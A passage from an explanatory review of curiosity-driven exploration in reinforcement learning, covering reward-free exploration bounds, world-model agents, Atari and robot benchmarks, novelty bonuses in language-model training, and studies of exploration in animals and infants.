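The world stayed the same between the two phases in these tests, which favours a world model. Rajeswar and colleagues also let the robots explore normally, then added delays, noise and changes to their bodies in the second phase. Robots that had explored still did better than those that started from scratch with the same amount of practice. In the milder versions, the four-legged robot did better than one that had practised ten times as long without exploring.

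*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) uses a similar method with a world model that represents objects and the relations between them. Its agent began interacting with objects early in free play, and could later manipulate them for new tasks by planning, without practising those tasks. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies disagreement to simulated driving, but its "zero-shot" test runs the exploration policy itself in an unfamiliar town. This measures how well that policy handles new roads, whereas Plan2Explore's test measures how well an agent can use its model to plan for a new reward.

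### What the theory guarantees

Experiments can test only a few reward functions, but Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can prepare for any reward function in a world with a limited number of states. The world has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each step. In the planning phase, which follows exploration, the agent receives a reward function and has to find a good policy using only its recordings.

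Their method gives the agent an artificial goal for every combination of state and time step:

1. The agent learns policies that reach each state at each time step as often as possible.
2. It runs a random mixture of these policies and records what happens.
3. It estimates the effects of each action by counting how often it led from one state to another.
4. Given a reward function, it plans with these estimates as if they were exact.

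The agent cannot learn much about a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes. Such a state contributes almost nothing to the expected reward, so it can be left out of the proof. For the other states, the estimates are good enough that every policy's predicted total reward is close to the true value. The policy with the highest predicted reward is therefore nearly optimal.

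With high probability, the resulting policies come within ε of the best possible total. This holds for all reward functions at once, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the data. The number of episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which is that any method with this guarantee needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in the hardest worlds. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, raised the bound to H³S²A/ε² for worlds where the effects of actions can change from one time step to the next. This matches the best known method, so the growth rates in such worlds are now settled apart from logarithms:

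| What the agent prepares for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² |
| A moderate number of possible rewards | H³SA/ε² |
| Every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² |

The number of episodes needed to prepare for every reward therefore quadruples when the number of states doubles or ε is halved, and it grows eightfold when the length of an episode doubles. In a world with 100 states, preparing for every reward takes very roughly 100 times as many episodes as learning a single task.

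The extra factor of S arises because the agent doesn't know which outcomes will matter. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of 100 rooms at random. If the agent knows that only room 7 contains a reward, it needs to estimate just the probability of reaching that room, but if any combination of rooms could contain rewards, it has to estimate the probabilities for all 100.

A weaker guarantee requires far fewer exploration episodes. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that for a moderate number of possible rewards, an agent that explores without reward needs about as many episodes as for one known reward, at least when ε is very small. Ridel and Cohen's new method relaxes this condition on ε. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) had already proved that the number of exploration episodes can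 grow with only the logarithm of the number of tasks. With their method, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 at most triples the number of exploration episodes, whereas learning every task separately would take 100 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues' agent explores for a bonus that shrinks with repeated visits, much like the count-based bonus. Even for a single task, the upper bound on the experience it needs is about the same as for a version of the algorithm that receives the reward throughout. By this worst-case measure, ignoring the reward during exploration does not slow learning. In practice, a helpful reward can still speed up learning, and an agent that pursues it also collects reward while it learns.

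These results do not need the weakest assumption in Schmidhuber's argument, that what is easy to learn will also be useful. The agent learns about everything it can reach with reasonable probability, useful or not, which is practical only when S is small. The theorem also assumes that the agent can recognise each state exactly, that every episode starts afresh, and that the world works the same way in both phases. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so an agent could never visit every possible image. Plan2Explore relies on its networks to generalise from the images it has seen to similar ones, which the theorem does not cover.

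### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards compared

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, based on a newer version of Dreamer. They sort the rewards into three families:

- Curiosity (nine rewards) includes prediction error, disagreement, information gain and learning progress.
- Entropy (four rewards) encourages the agent to visit states unlike those it has seen often.
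- Competency (eleven rewards) includes empowerment and methods for learning distinguishable skills, such as DIAYN and DADS.

They also tried three kinds of world model. The first learns to reconstruct the current observation from the latent state. The second predicts a compressed version of the next observation. The third matches the latent state to a compressed version of the current observation, while discouraging redundancy between parts of the representation. The intrinsic reward affects the world model only by changing which experiences the agent collects.

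The zero-shot tests used the scores of an agent trained on the task as a reference for agents that had explored. On 25 control tasks, the exploring agents received body-state inputs, such as joint positions, and explored for 1 million steps. With many of the intrinsic rewards, they matched the reference scores. Keller and colleagues tested only the reconstructing model on these tasks. They also averaged scores over the middle half of the tasks, so an agent could fail on the hardest quarter without lowering the average.

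The results were much weaker in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent sees images, gathers materials and makes tools. It earns external reward for achievements such as making a stone pickaxe, and some achievements build on others. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best combination reached 51 per cent of the reference. Plain prediction error was among the strongest rewards. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks did not beat it in Craftax.

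Keller and colleagues suspect that competency rewards struggle with images because it is hard to estimate how strongly a skill or action affects such complex observations. But curious agents also did well in a walking task with images, so images alone don't explain the low scores in Craftax. Walking follows regular physical laws that a model can exploit at every step, whereas Craftax requires the agent to remember what it has found and combine it over long periods. Prediction error may also have succeeded partly because none of the tests included a noisy television.

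Across the experiments that used all three kinds of model, curiosity was the strongest family of rewards and worked best with the reconstructing model. The summary comparison uses the best four rewards from each family. This puts entropy at a disadvantage, because the comparison includes all four of its rewards but excludes the worst ones from the other families.

More elaborate rewards were often no better. Keller and colleagues measured how much exploration improved an agent's score after practice, averaged over nine settings, on a scale where the reference score is 100. Disagreement added 19.8 points, while two more complicated ways of estimating information gain added 18.0 and 10.7. Plain prediction error added 17.7, more than either of two versions that learn special features. Extra complexity did help Never Give Up, which rewards states that are new both within the recent past and over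 the agent's lifetime. It added 23.8 points, compared with 20.1 for its lifetime part alone. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, added more, at 25.8, so the ranking of families doesn't reliably predict how individual methods perform.

### From standing to walking and running

Keller and colleagues used a two-legged walker to test whether exploration produces a more reusable model than training on one task. One agent spent a million steps learning to stand. The others explored in the same environment for intrinsic reward alone. Each then trained policies for standing, walking and running inside its own world model.

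The best curious agents did better at walking and running than the agent that had learned to stand, even though standing is part of walking and gave that agent at least some relevant experience. With body-state inputs, the redundancy-reducing model supported strong transfer. With images, the reconstructing model worked particularly well for curiosity and entropy rewards, while competency rewards did much worse.

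Transfer was less consistent in a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. One curiosity reward led to complete success at opening a microwave, but no reward produced an agent that could open a hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL had any success with a burner, and it succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts.

In the few-shot tests, the agent kept its world model and its recent recordings but discarded everything it had learned about how to act. It then trained a new policy, partly in imagination and partly through practice. In Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, while an agent starting from scratch scored 5.9. The agent starting from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps, or 6.2 times as much practice, to reach 15.8.

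This ratio leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With them, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.1 million, so exploration took more steps than it saved on a single task. If it saved 2.6 million steps on every later task, the total saved would exceed the 5 million steps of exploration after two tasks. Keller and colleagues did not test a second task in Craftax.

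### When more imagined practice hurts

Imagined practice uses no steps in the real environment. To see whether more of it helps, Keller and colleagues compared policies with 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 training updates in imagination. For the walker with images, more updates improved both the zero-shot score and the score after real practice.

In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot score but made the agent worse at learning from real practice afterwards. Going to 500,000 updates didn't improve the zero-shot score any further and made later learning significantly worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the world model was accurate about familiar states but poor at predicting the steps needed for further progress. Suppose an agent has often collected wood but has never made a pickaxe. More imagined practice would make it better at collecting wood and more likely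 to keep doing it, so it might try fewer of the actions it could learn pickaxe-making from.

The policies with 500,000 updates had also trained alongside the world model during exploration, while the others started fresh afterwards. The decline between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is therefore better evidence than the results at 500,000 that imagined practice itself can do harm.

### Better data or a better model?

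When an agent does well in Keller and colleagues' comparison, its intrinsic reward may have led it to useful experiences, or its world model may have made better use of ordinary ones. The results can't fully separate these explanations. Most of the intrinsic rewards depend on the model's latent states, so changing the model also changes the intrinsic reward and the data the agent collects. The three kinds of model also differ in their extra networks and training settings. In the few-shot tests, the agent keeps its recorded experiences as well as its model, and either could explain the faster learning.

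In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) measured the value of exploration data on its own. They recorded a million steps of exploration, added the rewards for a task afterwards, and trained a new learner with no world model on the recordings alone. On four tasks with a two-legged walker, exploration data led to scores 106 per cent higher on average than data from an agent that had been learning to stand. In further tests, data that was one quarter exploration worked almost as well on new tasks as exploration data alone.

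Much of the benefit can therefore come from the recordings, even without a world model. But curiosity did not always produce the best recordings. When the task was to reach a point with a robot arm, random actions produced better recordings than any of the eight intrinsic rewards, because the curious agents spent too much time moving the arm outside the area where the targets were. To measure the model's contribution, researchers would have to train each kind of world model on the same recordings and compare the resulting policies.

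## What do experiments with sparse rewards show?

An experiment can make curiosity look useful simply because the curious agent had more practice or because the researchers put more work into its settings. A fair test gives the curious agent and one without curiosity the same total experience, including exploration. If the curious agent explores for 2 million steps and then practises a task for 100,000, the other should get 2.1 million steps on the task, unless several tasks share the exploration phase.

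Results depend heavily on β, the weight of the intrinsic reward, so a researcher who tries ten weights for the curious agent and reports the best one should also try ten settings for the agent it is compared with, such as different amounts of random action. The agent in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* instead learns a separate weight for each state, and raises it where intrinsic reward tends to come before external reward. In small grid worlds with sparse rewards, it learned from less data than agents with a fixed weight.

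Luck is a particular problem when rewards are sparse, because a run often either finds the reward or never does. Suppose two methods each succeed in half of their runs. With three runs per method, one will beat the other by at least two successes about 22 per cent of the time. With ten runs each, one will lead by at least seven about 0.3 per cent of the time.

The choice of tasks can also decide the result. In simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, the best intrinsic reward varied with the layout of the maze, so a researcher can favour a method just by choosing the maze.

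*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) comes closer to these standards than most work. It tests two novelty bonuses on tasks that require memory, with several types of memory network. In one task, the agent sees a cue and later chooses between two objects, so an agent that ignores the cue is right half the time. With one common type of network, runs without a bonus ended at 48 to 52 per cent success, and runs with a bonus at 75 to 100 per cent. Another type needed 12.6 million steps without a bonus to reach and hold a set level of success, and 0.7 million with one, which is 18 times faster.

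The paper includes a control agent with no memory. The bonus raised its success to 50 per cent but no further. This suggests that the bonus brought agents to the two objects, and that they needed memory to pick the right one. In another task, agents never held the required level of success without a bonus and reliably did with one. In a third, the bonus changed neither the final result nor the speed of learning.

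### The first experiments, 1991 to 2002

Schmidhuber credits three of his early systems with showing that intrinsic reward can speed up the collection of external reward: the 1991 system that rewarded learning progress, the 1995 system that rewarded information gain, and the two betting modules of 1997 to 2002. The 1991 and 1995 systems used standard reinforcement learning, and the experiments compared their exploration with random exploration. The 1991 experiments took place in a toy world.

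Random exploration is a weak baseline when rewards are sparse. An agent that acts at random keeps returning to places it has already been, so almost any rule that takes it somewhere new will lead it to a distant reward sooner. Outperforming this baseline shows that directed exploration helps, but not that learnable regularities are the best target. To show that, the experiments would have needed a second baseline that explored just as systematically with a different aim, such as visiting each state equally often.

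The test of the betting modules was stricter in one respect. Their objective was to maximize reward per unit of time, and every physical action and step of computation took time, including those used to design experiments and learn from them. Schmidhuber ran the system with and without external reward, and in both cases it went through several stages, reusing simple programs in more complex ones. In one simulation, seeking surprises helped the system collect external reward sooner.

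Schmidhuber calls the effect substantial in his 2010 overview but gives no figures. These experiments show that curiosity speeds up learning in some environments, but they provide little evidence about how common such environments are. External reward was also available while the agents were exploring, so the speed-up is evidence for adding a curiosity bonus to external reward.

### Curiosity in video games

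Video games let researchers test these ideas with camera-like images and long sequences of actions. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues gave agents a bonus reward for errors in predicting the features of an image that their actions can influence. One test used VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent earned external reward only for reaching an object in a maze of nine rooms. From the most distant starting point, the best route took about 350 steps. A standard learning algorithm never succeeded from there, but with the bonus it learned the task in about two thirds of its runs.

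In *Super Mario Bros.*, their agent received no external reward and still learned to cross about 30 per cent of the first level. An agent that dies early keeps seeing the same opening scenes, which it can soon predict, so it has to survive to see anything new. The game suits curiosity unusually well, though, because moving right both reveals new scenery and advances the agent through the level.

Pathak and colleagues also tried a separate exploration phase in VizDoom. An agent that had already explored without external reward learned more quickly to find the object than a curious agent that started from scratch, and it scored higher. However, its exploration steps were in addition to its practice on the task, so the comparison does not show that it needed less experience in total.

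The best-known test is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 agent DQN, which outscored people in many Atari games, scored 0 in this one. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues added their pseudo-count bonus to DQN. The agent then reached 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, compared with 2 rooms without the bonus.

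In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. In one run, it visited all 24 rooms. But the bonus did not improve scores in two of the other five games, *Pitfall!* and *Solaris*.

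In 2020 Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Never Give Up, the novelty reward that Keller and colleagues later tested in Craftax. Badia's agent trained a family of policies with different weights on the intrinsic reward, from zero to high. It scored 8,400 on average in *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents had scored nothing without human demonstrations or hand-made features. Its successor, Agent57, added a controller that learned which of these policies to use during training. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari test.

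| Player | Year | Average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no bonus | 2015 | 0 |
| Burda and colleagues' agent, no bonus | 2018 | 2,497 |
| Average human | | 4,753 |
| The same agent with random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, no knowledge of the game | 2019 | over 43,000 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 9,352 |

To reach these scores, the agents practised far longer than the human players, who had about two hours of practice. Burda and colleagues trained for almost 2 billion frames, about a year of continuous play. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years, to pass the human score in every game. In *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022), Kapturowski and colleagues reduced that to 390 million frames, about 75 days.

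Go-Explore, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, has the highest score in the table, although it has no intrinsic reward in the usual sense. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, picks one, preferring those it has rarely tried, returns there directly and explores at random. Afterwards it trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that agents with a bonus often forget how to get back to a promising place once its novelty has worn off, much as the curious robot arm lost its ability to lift cubes. Early versions of Go-Explore returned by reloading a saved state of the game, which a real robot cannot do.

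### Is Montezuma's Revenge typical?

Researchers had good reason to use *Montezuma's Revenge*, since ordinary agents failed at it so completely. But seeking novelty in this game leads to much the same behaviour as seeking points, because the keys and jewels lie in rooms the agent has not yet seen, and each room looks different.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) tested how far the success extends in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. Earlier papers had combined their bonuses with different learning algorithms, network designs and amounts of training, so nobody could tell how much each bonus contributed. Taïga and colleagues combined several of these bonuses, including pseudo-counts, random network distillation and Pathak's prediction error, with the same algorithm and trained every agent for the same number of frames.

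The bonuses still raised scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In other Atari games that researchers consider hard to explore, the bonuses gave no meaningful advantage over occasionally taking a random action, and in easier games they often lowered the score. Taïga and colleagues concluded that part of the reported progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from changes to the learning algorithm, and that good results in this game had hidden how slow progress was elsewhere.

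The finding that a fixed bonus helps in a few games and hurts in many is the strongest evidence against treating a bonus as a general improvement, because it comes from a kind of controlled comparison that the earlier papers lacked. Bonuses can still be useful. Consistent with this finding, Agent57 did well in all 57 games partly because it could turn its bonus down where it hurt performance. More recent methods need equally broad testing. Hou and colleagues reported an early start in *Montezuma's Revenge* for their learning-progress reward, but an advantage in that game is a poor predictor of performance in others.

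### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

Atari experiments mostly test an exploration bonus. To test a separate exploration phase, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Rajeswar and colleagues later used it with up to 2 million frames of exploration, followed by 100,000 frames to learn each task. The benchmark has four tasks each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Scores are percentages of what a reference agent achieves after training directly on the task for 2 million frames.

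Laskin and colleagues compared eight intrinsic rewards from three families (curiosity, entropy and competency), much the same families that Keller and colleagues compared later. The competency methods, which learn distinguishable skills, did worst overall. None of the eight methods solved the benchmark, and exploring for longer did not reliably raise the scores.

The ranking changed in 2022, when *CIC*, by Laskin, Liu and colleagues, introduced a skill-learning method that adapted 1.79 times as well as earlier skill-learning methods and 1.18 times as well as the next best method of any kind. In the same year, Rajeswar and colleagues' agent reached 94 per cent of the reference score on these 12 tasks, which left little room for improvement. Keller and colleagues' results in Craftax were much weaker, which suggests that the choice of test now matters more than the remaining differences between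 methods on walking robots.

The score does not count the frames used for exploration. Exploring for 2 million frames with each of three bodies, then training on 12 tasks for 100,000 frames each, takes 7.2 million frames. Training 12 reference agents takes 24 million. Exploring first therefore reaches 94 per cent of the reference score with less than a third of the experience, if all four tasks are needed for each body. With one task per body, exploring first takes 6.3 million frames and training the reference agents takes 6 million, so exploration saves nothing. The saving with four tasks may also be smaller than these totals suggest, since a reference agent could reach 94 per cent of its final score well before 2 million frames.

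Most of the benchmark also tests something other than sparse reward, because only the robot arm has to manage without frequent rewards.

### Training language models on final answers

Since 2025, curiosity bonuses have also been used to train language models. In a common form of training, a model writes a solution, often thousands of tokens long, to a mathematical problem, and a program checks only the final answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (or −1 in some versions). As in the playroom, the model gets no feedback on its progress along the way.

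A widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several solutions to each problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two out of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the signals are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Another algorithm, DAPO, drops such problems from training. *ExTra* (2026) describes a way to keep them and use the novelty of the solutions as an additional signal.

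This kind of training also tends to make solutions more alike, because the model keeps repeating whatever has worked. Researchers have tried many bonuses to counteract this. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for less predictable word choices, for unusual final answers, for solutions that differ in meaning from the others, and for errors in predicting a random network's output.

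#### Counting with coin flips

Counting visits is difficult here because a model almost never writes the same long text twice. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the counts with an extra network. Each time the model reaches a state (a partly written solution), the method flips 20 coins, records heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains the network to predict the results from the state. After one visit, the network can reproduce the flips exactly, so the average square of its outputs is 1. After four visits with different flips, its best prediction is their average, and the average square falls to about 1/4. After n visits, it is about 1/n. The network also generalises between similar states, so a new solution that resembles old ones counts as partly familiar.

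The method treats 1/n as the uncertainty about the reward in that state. It adds up the uncertainties in a solution and takes the square root of the sum. A hundred states with an uncertainty of 1 each therefore count as 10 instead of 100, so a model gains less by writing a very long solution.

Even so, the model could earn the bonus by writing something new but irrelevant. The network gave high values to new lines of reasoning, but also to Python code that did not help solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the highest values, drop isolated ones, and remove code and rare characters. Such text is the language model's version of a noisy television, and a designer who knew the task had to filter it out.

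They trained a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters using GRPO and DAPO, with and without the bonus. Average accuracy on six sets of problems rose from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with GRPO and from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent with DAPO. They also trained a general model to write database queries on one dataset, Bird, and tested it on another, Spider. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

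| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with bonus | DAPO | DAPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, at least once in 256 attempts | 53.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Spider, single attempt | 69.0 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Spider, at least once in 16 attempts | 94.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 88.5 |

AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, so the bonus raised the number solved with GRPO from 15 to 18. On Spider, training makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the untrained model solves more problems when allowed 16 attempts. The bonus closes less than a quarter of this gap.

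The bonus also can't help with problems the model never solves, which are where it most needs to explore. The method limits the bonus to a fraction of the original signal so that novelty doesn't outweigh correctness. When every solution to a problem is wrong, the original signal is zero, so the bonus is zero too. The bonus can still make a model vary its solutions to problems it sometimes solves.

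#### Surprise at its own words

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count solutions by converting each one into a short code. Most solutions ended up with the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts said little about novelty. They then used the model's own surprise instead:

r_int = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token | text so far)

T is the number of tokens in the solution, and π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The intrinsic reward is about 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. The method limits this bonus to a fraction of the external reward. For example, if correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, and the limit is 0.2, an unfamiliar correct solution can earn 1.2 and an unfamiliar wrong one −0.8. A confident wrong solution stays near −1, so the model unlearns its confident mistakes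 fastest.

Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters. With GRPO, the bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematical problems from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. Accuracy rose more slowly with the bonus at first but later became higher than without it, as one would expect if exploration slows learning before it helps.

How the bonus faded made as much difference as whether there was one:

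| Weight of the bonus during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falls along a curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then drops abruptly | 50.6% |

A bonus that never faded gave no average gain. The reported gain of 2.4 points comes from the best of the four schedules. Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same problems they used to measure the gain, so some of it may reflect the choice of schedule. Accuracy on each of the two AIME contests rose by 2.5 points, less than one problem out of 30.

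A second version works with PPO, an algorithm that also learns to predict the final reward from a partly written solution. This version uses several such predictors and rewards disagreement among them. Average accuracy rose from 46.5 per cent to 46.6 per cent with 2 predictors and to 48.6 per cent with 16.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, which may matter more than its effect on accuracy. In ordinary training, this difference was present early on but gradually disappeared, so the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

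#### Where a bonus added nothing

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions by searching for documents. The agent earned 1 point for a correct answer. In one version, it earned another 0.1 points if no other attempt in the same batch had found the same set of passages. The range of questions the agent could answer grew more without this bonus than with it.

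The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per question, so the bonus had little variety left to add. The comparison was also uneven, because a hardware problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. The comparison shows that the agent could improve without a bonus, but not that the bonus was harmful.

Too large an exploration bonus can also harm learning. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a bonus that encourages final answers the model has given fewer than four times and discourages all others. When all of the model's solutions to a problem are correct, the ordinary signal is zero and only the exploration signal remains. The model then learns to avoid the correct answer because it has given that answer too often.

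#### What kind of curiosity is this?

Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model solving a mathematical problem already has a perfect world model, because the next state is always the old text plus the token it adds. It can be uncertain only about which texts will earn the reward.

An agent of the kind Schmidhuber describes would get no reward for improving its world model in this setting, because there is nothing to improve. It could still look for regularities in mathematics, as the betting modules do when they make predictions about computations. But the bonuses tested so far reward unfamiliar text or disagreement about the reward during training on the task. The gains of two or three points are therefore evidence that variety helps a model search, but not that learning regularities without reward prepares it for later goals.

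### Evidence for a bonus and for a separate phase

Most experiments with sparse rewards, including those with the playroom, *Montezuma's Revenge* and the language models, test a bonus. The best of them show that a bonus can let an agent learn a task it would otherwise never learn. But the benefit depends heavily on the task, since identical bonuses had no effect on other games or other tests of memory in the same studies.

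Evidence that a separate exploration phase helps comes mainly from Craftax and simulated robots, including the saved copies of the curious robot arm. The gains are large if the exploration steps aren't counted or are shared across many tasks. Only a few of these tests combine a separate phase with sparse external reward, where the gains should be largest according to Schmidhuber's argument.

| Setting | Exploration cost | Gain | Main doubt |
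|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus: early simulations (1991–2002) | Part of the run | External reward sooner | Toy worlds, and random exploration as the usual rival |
| Bonus: VizDoom maze (2017) | Part of the run | Success in about two thirds of runs instead of none | One maze, few runs |
| Bonus: *Montezuma's Revenge* (2018) | Part of almost 2 billion frames | 8,152 points instead of 2,497 | Little or no gain in most other games |
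| Bonus: memory tasks (2026) | Part of the run | Up to 18 times faster | No effect on one of three tasks |
| Bonus: language models, Zhang and colleagues | A second network the size of the model | 1.7 to 2.7 points | Needs filters suited to the task |
| Bonus: language models, Dai and colleagues | Slower progress early in training | 2.4 points | Best of four schedules, chosen on the test problems |
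| Separate phase: VizDoom (2017) | Extra steps before the task | Faster learning, higher score | Exploration steps come on top of practice |
| Separate phase: simulated robots (2021–2022) | 2 million frames per body | Up to 94% of the reference score after brief practice | Mostly frequent rewards, and a saving only if tasks share the exploration |

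## Do animals and children gain from exploring without reward?

Schmidhuber's argument starts with a baby, so studies of babies and animals are a natural way to test it. They are relevant to three claims: that animals explore without reward, that they prefer to explore what they can learn, and that exploring helps them reach goals later. A rat's preference for new rooms supports only the first claim. Few studies have tested all three together.

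### Exploring for its own sake

Animals almost certainly explore without reward. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes rats that prefer new places and objects, and learn movements whose only effect is to make something new appear. In some experiments, rats chose novelty over food or crossed an electrified grid to reach something new.

In one task, monkeys had an even chance of a large or a small reward, and could first look at either a cue that revealed which was coming or one that revealed nothing. They preferred the informative cue, although it didn't change what they received. In a later study, monkeys gave up a little juice to see the informative cue.

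Rats, monkeys and people also avoid novelty in many experiments. One explanation that Oudeyer and colleagues discuss is that animals learn the kinds of situation where new things tend to turn out badly.

### Do they prefer what they can learn?

The monkeys' choices are weaker evidence for the second claim. Once they knew what each cue meant, they could use it to predict the next reward but learned nothing more from it about how the task worked. Some results are even evidence against the claim. An animal that wanted only to learn should lose interest in sights and sounds as they become familiar, but Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, cite experiments in which mice sought out highly variable ones just as much, or more, after becoming familiar with them.

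The evidence from infants is better. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of events on a screen. They calculated how surprising each event was using a simple model based on counts of earlier events. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising.

This fits Schmidhuber's account, in which a baby tires of both the dark room and the noisy screen. However, a fair coin gives one bit of surprise on every toss, so an infant that preferred moderate surprise could keep watching after there was nothing left to learn. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli and colleagues (2020) instead calculated how much each event would change an ideal learner's beliefs. Eight-month-olds were more likely to look away when there was less to learn.

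In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a ball that seemed to roll through a solid wall, or a toy car that seemed to float in the air. These infants learned which sound the toy made more readily than infants who had seen an ordinary event. They also preferred exploring that toy to exploring a new one, and tended to bang the ball but drop the car. The experiment did not test whether they would lose interest in a surprise they could never explain, so it cannot show whether learning progress or prediction error drove their exploration. The infants also had no later goal for which this knowledge was useful.

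### Simulated fish and flies

Researchers can also give a simulated animal an intrinsic reward and check whether it behaves like a real one. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) tried this with a behavior seen in young zebrafish. When experimenters hold a fish's head still in a virtual arena, so that swimming no longer changes what it sees, the fish struggles for a while and then gives up.

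The simulated fish first learned a world model in ordinary water, and the researchers then stopped updating that model. In the new arena, the fish learned a second model. Its intrinsic reward depended on how the gap between the two models' predictions compared with its recent size. With this reward, the fish switched between swimming and passivity much as real fish do. Its network's activity also accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in recordings of neurons and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell. Rewards based on prediction error, model disagreement and an existing form of learning progress did not produce stable switching. But the researchers designed their reward with this switching in mind, so the match in behaviour is less impressive than the one in brain activity.

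Kutscher and colleagues compared 20 existing intrinsic rewards in a simulated fruit fly. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forwards, turning or grooming. After training, they put the simulated fly on a virtual treadmill and compared it with nine real flies. In real flies, activity in one brain region predicts the direction of a turn about 8 to 15 seconds ahead, somewhat better than chance. The table shows how often a statistical model predicted the direction correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

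| | From internal activity | From earlier movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

Kutscher and colleagues consider DIAYN the best match, partly because its ratio is the same as the flies', although Never Give Up's percentages are closer to theirs. DIAYN is also supported by the fact that its nine skills differed in their preference for left or right turns about as widely as the nine flies did. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy while the population covers many.

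Such comparisons can count against a candidate reward. Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction, unlike real flies. But a good fit does not prove that a fly's brain computes the same reward, because different objectives can lead to similar behaviour and activity. It also cannot show that exploring is useful, because Kutscher and colleagues did not give their flies a later goal.

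### Latent learning

The oldest direct tests of the third claim used rats in mazes. Many psychologists in the 1920s held that an animal learns only when a reward follows its behaviour. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett let hungry rats run a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, while another found none for the first six days. Croake (1973) reports in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* that the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once these rats had found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as the others. Psychologists call this latent learning, because it stays hidden until the animal has a reason to use it.

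Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with three groups:

| Food at the end of the maze | Errors |
|---|---|
| Every day | Fell steadily |
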